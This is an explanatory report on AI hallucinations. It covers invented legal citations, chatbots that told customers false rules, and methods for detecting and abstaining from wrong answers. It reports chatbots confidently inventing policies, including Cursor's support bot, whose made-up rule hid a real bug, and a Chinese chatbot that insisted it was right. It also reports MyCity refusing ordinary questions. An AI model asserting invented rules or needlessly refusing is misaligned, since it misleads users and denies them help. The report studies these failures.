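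The quarterly count fell from 462 at the start of 2026 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the final quarter when Robert's article appeared. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models. He may be right, but the counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and Robert's article, but only 117 cases were from the final quarter, so some of the new entries must have been older decisions he had only just found. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice.

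Evidence from older models is mixed. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), researchers at Princeton gave eight versions of ChatGPT's default model the same 92 legal drafting tasks. About 25% of the citations from early versions were invented or had the wrong case name. That share fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. But GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so these results don't rule out Charlotin's explanation for 2026.

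Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, can't provide an error rate because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-generated text. It includes only decisions in which a court discussed fake citations, not every fake citation. It covers the United States best because American court records are easier to get. The cause of a fake citation can also be uncertain. Law360 Canada counted 111 Canadian decisions that flagged non-existent cases, and in 29 of them the court did not establish whether AI was responsible.

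### Why courts catch these errors, and when they don't

Courts are unusually good at finding invented cases because the opposing side benefits from exposing them. Avianca's lawyers were paid to look for weaknesses in Mata's argument, and they could check his citations against published decisions. A judge then ruled on who was right. The doctors who used Watson for Oncology had no comparable record of correct treatments to check against.

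This works only if the opponent checks. In Noland v. Land of the Free, a California case, the opposing lawyers learned of the fabricated citations only after the court demanded an explanation, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. A Texas court has urged all parties to flag such errors because they could "persist undetected". Lawyers may also trust a colleague's work, as LoDuca did, or show automation bias by trusting a tool that is usually right.

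If nobody opposes a filing, the judge or a clerk has to find the error without help. An opponent without a lawyer may not help much, because people who represent themselves usually can't search the commercial databases. Liu and colleagues add that many of these people don't know AI can invent cases, so they are also likely to cite some in their own filings.

Much legal advice never reaches a court. Suppose a landlord's letter cites an invented case to show that a tenant has to leave, and the tenant moves out. No judge sees the letter, so it can't appear in Charlotin's database. The database also can't count a client who drops a good claim because a chatbot cited an invented precedent against it.

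### Automatic citation checks

Software can look up every citation in a document before a lawyer files it. Charlotin offers one such checker, Pelaikan, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Checking whether a case supports a claim is harder, and Liu and colleagues tested how well language models can do it.

The researchers took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI-generated text was unlikely, and put errors into half of them. Some citations led to no case or to the wrong one. Others had a wrong page number, a quotation with a word or two changed, or a false account of the decision. They added 300 case summaries written by language models, most of them wrong. The models then worked as agents, searching legal databases and updating a written assessment after each step.

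GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, with an F1 score of 55.0%. F1 combines the share of errors found with precision, the share of alarms that were right. If both figures come from the same set of citations, precision was only about 41%, so most of the alarms were false. That may be acceptable to a lawyer who can check each alarm with a few minutes' reading, but a judge shouldn't accuse anyone based on an alarm alone.

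The agent reliably detected non-existent cases and mismatched names. It found 83.2% of the misrepresented decisions but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the page numbers of the printed volumes. It averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, so checking a long brief would be slow. In older state supreme court briefs, it found several real mistakes unrelated to AI.

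### What courts now require

American federal courts could already punish Schwartz and LoDuca under Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules, by which anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. Some courts have since added explicit requirements. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The accuracy requirement matters most for cases like Leiske, because a lookup can only establish that an authority exists.

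Other courts rely on existing duties. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certification rule for AI and decided against it, according to Vaquill. In June 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. It told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and their opponents immediately and "disclose its source". Courts often reduce the penalty for lawyers who do this, which gives lawyers a reason to report their own mistakes.

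In 2024, a federal court in Ohio warned a lawyer that it would disregard citations without an exact page number. With that number, an opponent or clerk can often check a claim by reading one page instead of the whole decision.

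## Customer-service and government chatbots that gave wrong rules

Air Canada, New York City and the software company Anysphere each ran a chatbot that gave false rules directly to the public. A customer who asks a company's chatbot about refunds usually has nobody to check the answer, and has little reason to doubt it because it comes from the company that makes the rules.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

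Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the discount "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". This was false. Air Canada did not accept applications after the trip, as stated on the bereavement travel page that the chatbot linked to in its reply.

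Moffatt bought a full-price ticket that day and a return ticket five days later, then applied for the discount on 17 November. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the months of emails that followed. On 5 February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, an employee admitted that the answer contained "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. By then, the false rule had gone uncorrected for at least 89 days.

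Moffatt took the airline to the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. The customer reasonably relied on it.
5. The customer lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated part of the airline's website as a separate legal person. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page. This is a better argument, since one click would have exposed the contradiction. But Rivers found that a customer had no reason to know which part of the website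 was accurate, and that Air Canada hadn't explained why its page deserved more trust than its chatbot. A third defence, based on the airline's contract terms, failed because Air Canada didn't file them.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages were meant to cover the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the discounted tickets would have cost. The prices listed in the decision give a difference of $670.88, so Rivers seems to have made two $10 arithmetic errors.

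The chatbot's answer may well have been a script that an employee wrote, although commentators often list this case among AI hallucinations. Air Canada never told the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A scripted mistake goes to every customer who asks the same thing, and it is easy to find. Air Canada had both the chatbot's text and the page that contradicted it, and anyone who compared them would have seen the problem. The employees who handled refunds knew the real rule, but the airline didn't acknowledge what the chatbot was telling people until a customer provided a screenshot.

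### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners, built with Microsoft's AI service. The city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages. On 29 March 2024, the news organizations The Markup and THE CITY reported that the chatbot was advising people to break the law. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) recounts that the chatbot told users that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All of this is illegal, with rare exceptions for landlords.

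A business owner who believed the answer about tips would have had no reason to complain, and the workers it harmed would not have seen the conversation. The city could have caught at least one of the errors by checking its own website, which Quartz found listed discrimination against tenants on rental assistance as illegal since 2008. About six months after the launch, the journalists found the errors by asking questions whose answers they could look up.

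New York City kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it, and his chief adviser compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that improved over time. The city added a warning on the page against using the answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. Weeks earlier, the commissioner for small business services had said "That can't happen to government" after mentioning the Air Canada case at a public panel.

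Later changes improved some of the chatbot's answers and seem to have narrowed the range of questions it would accept. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money. A member of his transition team had read the 2024 reporting, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February, 22 months after the first report, the chatbot was gone.

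### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, Cursor, Anysphere's program for writing code with AI, began logging some users out when they switched between computers. One of them wrote to customer support, and an AI system called "Sam" replied with a policy that didn't exist. eWeek quotes the reply: "Cursor is designed to work with one device per subscription".

Users at first believed the false answer and were furious, because many programmers work on several machines. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and that some people said they were cancelling their subscriptions. The complaints reached Michael Truell, one of Anysphere's founders, who knew the company's policies and wrote, "Hey! We have no such policy." If Sam had invented a rule that users found reasonable, they would probably have followed it without complaining.

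The invented rule also concealed a real fault. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes Truell's later explanation that a timing error on slow connections was creating unwanted sessions and logging people out. Each email about the logouts was in effect a bug report, but Sam replied that nothing was broken. Anysphere had recently changed how it handled sessions, so a sudden run of these emails should have attracted attention. The company could also have searched Sam's replies for policies that didn't exist.

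The company fixed the fault, refunded the user who had raised it, and began labelling AI replies to support emails.

### Who answers for a chatbot's statement

The best-documented case of 2026 comes from Germany, where a chatbot run by Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company, described the company's two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They weren't, and according to the judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company's website had never claimed they were. The website had advertised that some current and former employees held specialist titles, so the chatbot may have attributed those titles to the managing doctors.

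The association sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company. HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) points out that the court, like the Canadian tribunal, refused to regard the chatbot as a third party. The ruling was not yet final in June, when CMS (2026) noted that the company could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

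Both decisions support holding a company responsible for its chatbot as it would be for a human employee. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) also defends this rule. Without this rule, a company could escape responsibility for bad advice by replacing the employee with software.

A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, describes a man named Liang who asked a chatbot about a university and got the wrong location for its main campus. The chatbot insisted that it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise expressed no legal intention and that the developer wasn't liable. One possible distinction is that Liang's chatbot was describing another organization's campus, while Air Canada and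 Aesthetify used chatbots on their own websites to answer questions about themselves.

In June 2026, a German court treated false statements in an AI Overview as Google's own, even though Google presents its overviews as summaries of other people's pages. According to ASIS International, the court also found that warning users to verify the information did not protect the company. Google said it would appeal. If the ruling stands, disclaimers like New York's may offer little legal protection in Germany.

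American lawyers use the doctrine of apparent authority to discuss whether a chatbot's statements bind a business. Under this doctrine, a business can be bound by a representative who had no permission to make a deal, if the business gave customers good reason to think the representative had it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* considers a chatbot that issued a code for an 80% discount it had no authority to offer. The customer paid a deposit on a large order, but the owner refunded it and cancelled the order, and nobody tested the doctrine in court.

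Liability gives companies a reason to look for errors, but it depends on customers discovering the mistake, keeping proof and persisting. Moffatt had a screenshot and spent 15 months on a claim worth a few hundred dollars. Publicity can bring a faster remedy. In 2026, a Canadian BMW dealership's chatbot gave the $27,162.79 that a customer owed on his car as the price the dealership would pay for it. The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (2026) reports that the dealership honoured the offer after CBC News called.

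### How a believed error counts as a success

Businesses commonly judge a support chatbot by how many conversations it closes without help from staff, what each contact costs and how customers rate it. A wrong answer can score well on all three if the customer believes it.

Suppose 1,000 customers put questions to each of two chatbots, and both answer 900 correctly. On the other 100, the first chatbot invents a rule. Ninety customers believe it and leave, and ten ask for a person. The second chatbot passes all 100 to staff. If a chat costs $0.50 and a conversation with staff another $8, the results are:

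| | Invents a rule | Passes the question to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who leave with a false rule | 90 | 0 |
| Conversations closed without staff | 990 | 900 |
| Average cost per customer | $0.58 | $1.30 |

A manager who saw only the last two rows would choose the first chatbot. Some of its errors will cost the company money later, but another department may pay for them. Moffatt's complaint, for example, began as a refund application. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that no refund is available, the customer may never apply, and the error then saves the company money.

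User ratings are little better. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) counted more than 2,200 questions to the MyCity chatbot in July and August 2025 but only 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The city's technology office calculated negative feedback as around 2.25% of all responses, but the comptroller calculated it as 71% of ratings and objected that the office was treating users who left no rating as satisfied.

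The objection is correct, but 71% isn't an error rate either, because annoyed users are probably more likely to leave a rating. Ratings also tend to pick up refusals rather than confident wrong answers, because users notice at once when the chatbot won't answer. A shopkeeper wrongly told that he may refuse cash might well give a thumbs-up.

The office also claimed an accuracy of over 95%. It had divided by the number of prompts in its log instead of the number of questions asked, and had left out answers it marked "Room for Improvement". The auditors calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August when they divided by the number of questions asked. The office's report for that month listed no inconsistent answers, but the auditors got some by asking the same question twice.

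### Approved text, handovers and test questions

One way to prevent invented rules is to restrict a chatbot to text that staff have approved. A language model can write its answers from approved pages. MyCity was supposed to work this way, but it still contradicted the city's own website, so access to the right page is not enough. A stricter version lets the software choose only among answers that a person has written. Such a system couldn't have invented Sam's policy, but it can choose the wrong answer or repeat one that is out of date. If Air Canada's chatbot was scripted, it already had this control. Taking the answer directly from the policy page would have been safer, because the airline would have had only one version of the rule to maintain.

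Operators can also restrict which questions a chatbot accepts, though this can block legitimate ones. The technology office reviewed 48 questions that MyCity should have answered and found that it had failed to answer 23, including one about who the mayor was. The chatbot told some users who asked about trash collection or business licences that its knowledge was "limited to New York City government topics". Small differences in wording also changed whether it gave a useful answer. It had none for "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but gave a detailed one when the auditors moved "kid" to the end. The auditors noted that this sensitivity to wording is especially unfair to people still learning English.

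Another control is to send a question to staff when the system's confidence falls below a threshold, much as Watson didn't answer clues when its confidence was low. The evidence comes mainly from research on question answering, where thresholds reduce errors but work much less well on unfamiliar questions. A threshold also can't catch a mistake in the approved text, because the system's confidence is likely to be high when it accurately copies an outdated rule.

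From 1 January 2027, California will require large companies to put customers who ask for a person through to one within 15 minutes, or to schedule a conversation within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). Companies must also disclose that a chatbot is artificial. The law should help customers who are stuck, but those who believe a false answer have no reason to ask for a person. It applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so it would not have covered Anysphere, which had about $100 million at the time of the Cursor incident.

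Test questions can find errors before customers do. Staff write a list of questions with correct answers, then ask the chatbot those questions after every change to a policy, a web page or the underlying model. The question "Can I apply for a bereavement fare after my trip?" would have exposed the error in Air Canada's chatbot. The evidence that such tests find errors is good, since the journalists and the auditors both found mistakes in MyCity quickly with a version of this method. It is less clear how much regular testing reduces the number of people misled, because none of these cases compares a chatbot with and without it.

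The comptroller recommended structured testing of this kind. The technology office disagreed, saying it already tested the chatbot, but the evidence it supplied was a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The city expanded the chatbot to cover general government services in March 2025, so even a thorough test from 2023 would have provided little information about the newer answers.

A list of test questions covers only the problems that somebody thought of. Anysphere might not have included a question about using two computers, since it had no rule on the subject, so operators also need to check a random sample of real conversations. They also need to repeat each test question if the chatbot's answers can vary. If it gives the wrong rule in 20% of attempts, a single test misses the error 80% of the time, while ten independent attempts all miss it only about 11% of the time (0.8^10).

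## Detecting guesses by asking again and by reading internal signals

Repeating a question can expose a guess even without a known right answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so at least two had to be wrong. Software can automate this check by asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers differ in meaning. Other software looks for signs of guessing in the model's internal calculations. Neither method needs a person to review each answer, but repetition misses errors that the model makes every time.

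### Semantic entropy

The best-known way to measure the disagreement is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed it to detect "confabulations". By this they mean answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. The method has four steps:

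1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness in its choice of words for the answers to differ.
2. Sort the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. A language model judges this in the context of the question, because "Paris" means "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to a question about France's capital.
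3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread over them.
4. Flag the question if the entropy is above a chosen threshold.

If $p_i$ is the share of the answers in group $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

When the researchers asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutation of the same protein. Suppose that six of ten answers say G12C, three say G12D and one names another protein. The entropy is

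$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with different meanings would give 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, whether they are right or wrong. A high value doesn't mean the model's most common answer is wrong, since the largest group in the example is the right one.

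This version only counts answers, so anyone who can ask a chatbot questions can use it. The standard version also uses the probability the model gave each wording, but the two performed about the same.

Grouping matters because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. Without it, ten wordings of "Paris" would score 2.30 nats, the same as ten different cities. But the grouping can be too fine. When the researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The software put these in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer.

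### Test results and costs

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and school mathematics. They withheld the passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes with them. GPT-4 marked the answers against the answer key. These are the average AUROCs over all 30 combinations of model and question set:

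| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's verdict on its own answer, after up to 20 marked examples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Sampled answers, without grouping | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy was clearly the best of the four, with an average AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. But in the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a system with an AUROC in this range still had to discard a large share of its valid answers to remove most of its errors.

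Longer texts are harder to check this way, because two versions of a biography can differ just by covering different parts of a life. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Software split the biographies into 150 claims, 45 of which were wrong. For each claim, it wrote six questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Each claim's score was the average entropy across its six questions. This method found wrong claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

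That procedure takes 18 extra answers for each claim, or 2,700 for the 150 claims. A short question needs only ten, but this still multiplies the computation needed to answer it, especially with a reasoning model that writes out long intermediate steps each time. The software also has to compare the answers, which takes nine comparisons if all ten agree and 45 if all ten differ. Checking therefore takes the most computation for the questions on which the model is most uncertain.

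Some versions need less computation. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, compare only the model's main answer with the ten others, or ask the model in a single prompt how many of the others match it. Kalai and colleagues used just two answers per question in their SimpleQA experiment. Fewer samples are more likely to miss disagreement, though. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time and one other answer the rest of the time, two samples will disagree in 18% of cases, while ten will contain some disagreement in 65%.

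### Errors that the model repeats

If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, taking more samples won't reveal the error. Farquhar and colleagues excluded misconceptions learned from the training data and systematic failures of reasoning from what semantic entropy is meant to detect. But they argued that arbitrary errors were one of the main kinds, because semantic entropy did better than embedding regression, which can also detect other kinds of error.

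That was a reasonable inference about the models they tested, but arbitrary errors may be a smaller share of the total in larger models. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models each question 15 times with some randomness and once with none. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same. In larger models, up to about 70 billion parameters, errors where the answers varied were much rarer, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more so.

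Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. On self-consistent errors it had 0.36 to 0.54, which is no better than chance and often worse. The test partly guarantees this result, since the researchers selected errors that don't vary, while right answers sometimes do. The finding about larger models is more informative, because it means the method can become less useful as models improve. For example, if the AUROC is 0.90 for errors that vary and 0.45 for the rest, a model whose errors vary 80% of the time has an overall AUROC of 0.81. If a larger model makes far fewer errors that vary but just as many self-consistent ones, so that only half of its errors vary, the overall AUROC falls to 0.675.

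Agreement between samples can be weak evidence that an answer is right. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), in some datasets nearly half of the answers that models repeated with the same meaning were wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy with five samples on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers had slightly higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the AUROC was only 0.58. Models learn these misconceptions from human-written text and repeat them consistently across samples.

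*HACK* (2025) reports that even more of the errors appeared certain when researchers halved the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Agreement between answers may therefore mean very little if an operator samples at a low temperature to get tidy answers.

Several refinements are meant to catch some of the missed errors. *Semantic Energy* replaces the probabilities with a measure based on the model's raw scores. This could help because raw scores can differ even when the probabilities are identical, as they did for the two passages in the bridge example. Another option is to reword the question instead of repeating it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that persist through every rewording from "semantic illusions", where the model gets the original question wrong but at least one equivalent version right. Rewording can expose semantic illusions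 even if ten answers to the original question all agree. The paper calls the persistent errors "confabulation", which is almost the reverse of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by the term.

A refusal can also produce low entropy. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) studied a related entropy measure and found that it could not distinguish trained refusals such as "I don't know" from confident correct answers. Software can identify refusals first, as Farquhar and colleagues did for the biographies. More seriously, on questions about citations, the measure tended to be lower for wrong answers than for correct ones. The paper recommends looking up the source for those questions instead, and a lawyer checking for invented cases should probably do the same.

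### Twenty-two questions a day for ten weeks

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a test in which staff asked several leading public chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff judged the answers by hand on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

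Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind some of the most sensitive questions. But the models were clearly inconsistent in a few cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Someone who asked only once and got a bad answer could not have known that the same chatbot had answered properly the day before.

Asking again may not reveal the other errors that Full Fact found. Chatbots sometimes presented out-of-date information as current, and several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Suppose a benefit rate rises in April and a model's training data includes only the old rate. The model can give the old rate ten times out of ten, with an entropy of 0. Full Fact caught errors like this because its staff had prepared benchmark answers.

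Variation over ten weeks is also harder to interpret than variation among ten samples taken within a minute, because the company may have updated the model in the meantime. If the rule itself has changed, a chatbot whose answer never varies is wrong.

### Self-ratings and probes

Researchers who can't rely on repetition can ask the model to assess its answer or examine how it produced the answer. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried both in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. For P(True), the method in the table above, they showed a model several of its own answers, proposed one and asked whether it was true. The score was the probability the model assigned to "True". For P(IK), short for "I know", they trained the model further to predict whether it would get a question right.

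Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models rate their confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities on a scale of 1 to 10 after each task. Ratings of effort and ability often predicted failure better than confidence did. Using the best rating for each model raised the AUROC by about 7 to 10 percentage points on average. That gain somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers could identify the best rating only after seeing the results.

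A probe can make a similar prediction without any retraining of the model. It is a small classifier that reads the model's activations. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces as it processes text. The simplest probe calculates

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where $h$ is a list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length and $b$ is a constant. Researchers choose $w$ and $b$ to fit examples with known outcomes. After that, checking a new answer costs almost nothing, because the model has to calculate its activations anyway. But many companies don't let customers see the activations, so an outside operator often can't use a probe.

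To train a probe that detects errors, researchers need a set of questions, the model's answers and a label marking each answer right or wrong. A new model needs a new probe because its activations have different meanings. A classifier also learns from mistakes in its labels, so if the answer key contains a popular misconception, the probe learns to treat it as true. In an audit for *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a reviewer found that 40 of 150 responses were correct although the automatic marking had rejected them. The sample wasn't random, so this isn't an error rate.

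Tan and colleagues tested probes on four models, using trivia and school science questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs:

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

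Probes were much better than repetition at finding self-consistent errors, so the activations must contain some information that the repeated answers don't. *The Confidence Manifold* found the same on TruthfulQA, where its probes reached 0.77 to 0.92. When Tan and colleagues added a probe that read a second model's activations, detection of self-consistent errors improved in every case.

It is less clear how well probes work on new subjects. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, a probe trained on one question set and tested on the other lost some accuracy but remained useful. This was a fairly easy test, though, because both sets contain short factual questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that embedding regression, a simple probe, performed worse when its training questions came from a different set than its test questions. Semantic entropy needs no training, which is an advantage when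 nobody can predict what users will ask.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* describes a trained checker that reads the question and a proposed answer, and that worked better on the kind of questions it was trained on than on others. The researchers trained it on 8,000 labelled answers to trivia questions from the model Qwen3-14B. On new trivia questions, the system with the checker answered 30.9% of the questions and got 14.5% of those wrong, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a calibrated version of P(True). On questions from Google searches, 43% of its answers were wrong, down from 64% without the checker. Even so, the study's scoring penalized errors enough that the system would have scored higher by refusing every one of these questions.

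### How a model decides whether to answer

A probe can detect a likely error without explaining why the model answered at all. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers partly explained how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer by studying its features, which are patterns of activation with a recognizable meaning. Features for "can't answer" were active by default, and features for a familiar name switched them off. The model therefore named Michael Jordan's sport but declined to name one for Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model invented a sport for Batkin.

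The mechanism can fail when the model has learned a name but not the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one that he didn't write. The familiar name had probably suppressed the refusal.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a more general mechanism in ten open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. They used questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that don't contain the answer, and questions that need several documents when one is missing. Just before the model writes its first word, it has a raw score for every word it could begin with. The researchers subtracted the highest score for a word that begins an abstention, such as "Unsure", from the highest score for any other word:

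$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

If $\Delta$ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of $\Delta$ correctly predicted whether the model would answer. $\Delta$ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81. For 27% of them, it was still zero or more, so the models leaned towards answering despite having information that the questions were unanswerable.

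To find which parts of the model were responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each one. They trained the gates to raise $\Delta$ for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones, while also pushing every gate first open and then closed. Most gates moved as pushed. The few that didn't, typically about 5%, identified the parts that matter for the decision to answer or abstain. The parts that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining tended to be in later layers and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

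Amplifying the parts that favour abstention isn't a good fix. At moderate strength, it cut wrongful answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised wrongful refusals of answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small network that read all the identified parts did better, raising the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points over the sign of $\Delta$ and reducing wrongful refusals to 12.7%. It also beat the sign of $\Delta$ by an average of 6.9 points on two sets of questions it hadn't trained on. Semantic entropy did badly on the original questions, with average AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.60, depending on the model.

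The labels for this network indicate whether a question is answerable, not whether the model's answer is right. The network could help with a question about a missing document, but the researchers didn't test whether it detects a wrong birthday, since a question about a birthday is answerable.

Tracing a model's decisions is also hard to do reliably. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that its method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Simple probes are a different tool, but they also call for caution because their results on new subjects are mixed.

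### Turning a score into a decision

Entropy, self-ratings and probes all produce a number, but someone still has to decide when the system should decline to answer. One option is to let the model decide. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. They also asked for a confidence score and added principles such as telling the truth. Under this scoring, answering is better than saying "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above 70%.

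With the payoffs stated in the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions about little-known subjects instead of 97%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. That is a large improvement from a prompt alone. But a model that followed the payoffs and judged its chances accurately would have been wrong on at most 30% of the questions it answered, so stating the payoffs does not guarantee that error rate.

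Conformal abstention sets the threshold from data and does provide a guarantee. In the version by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, the operator collects a calibration set of $n$ questions with known answers and gives the model's answer to each one a confidence score, such as the number of extra samples that agree with it. Let $E(\lambda)$ be the number of calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly if it abstained below a score of $\lambda$. If the operator will tolerate an error rate of $\alpha$, the method picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

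$$\frac{E(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With a tolerance of 5%, the threshold can let through 49 errors on 999 calibration questions but only four on 99, so a small calibration set makes the threshold slightly stricter.

The next question is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer if it comes from the same source as the calibration questions, because it is then equally likely to be any one of the 1,000. The extra 1 in the formula counts the next question as a possible error, so at most 50 of the 1,000 get a wrong answer, and the chance that the next question is one of them is at most 5%. This limit holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also describe stricter versions that limit this risk.

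The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If it answers only 20% of them, a quarter of its answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, therefore set a lower limit on precision. Their limit rests on a simple relation:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{accuracy on all questions} \times \text{share of right answers kept}}{\text{coverage}}$$

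A system's precision, the share of its answers that are right, depends on how well its confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions and the system answers half of the questions. If it keeps 75% of the right answers, its precision is 0.6 × 0.75 / 0.5, or 90%. If the score is useless, it keeps only half of the right answers and the precision stays at 60%. With a score based on internal signals, the method reached an average precision of 75% on six sets of questions.

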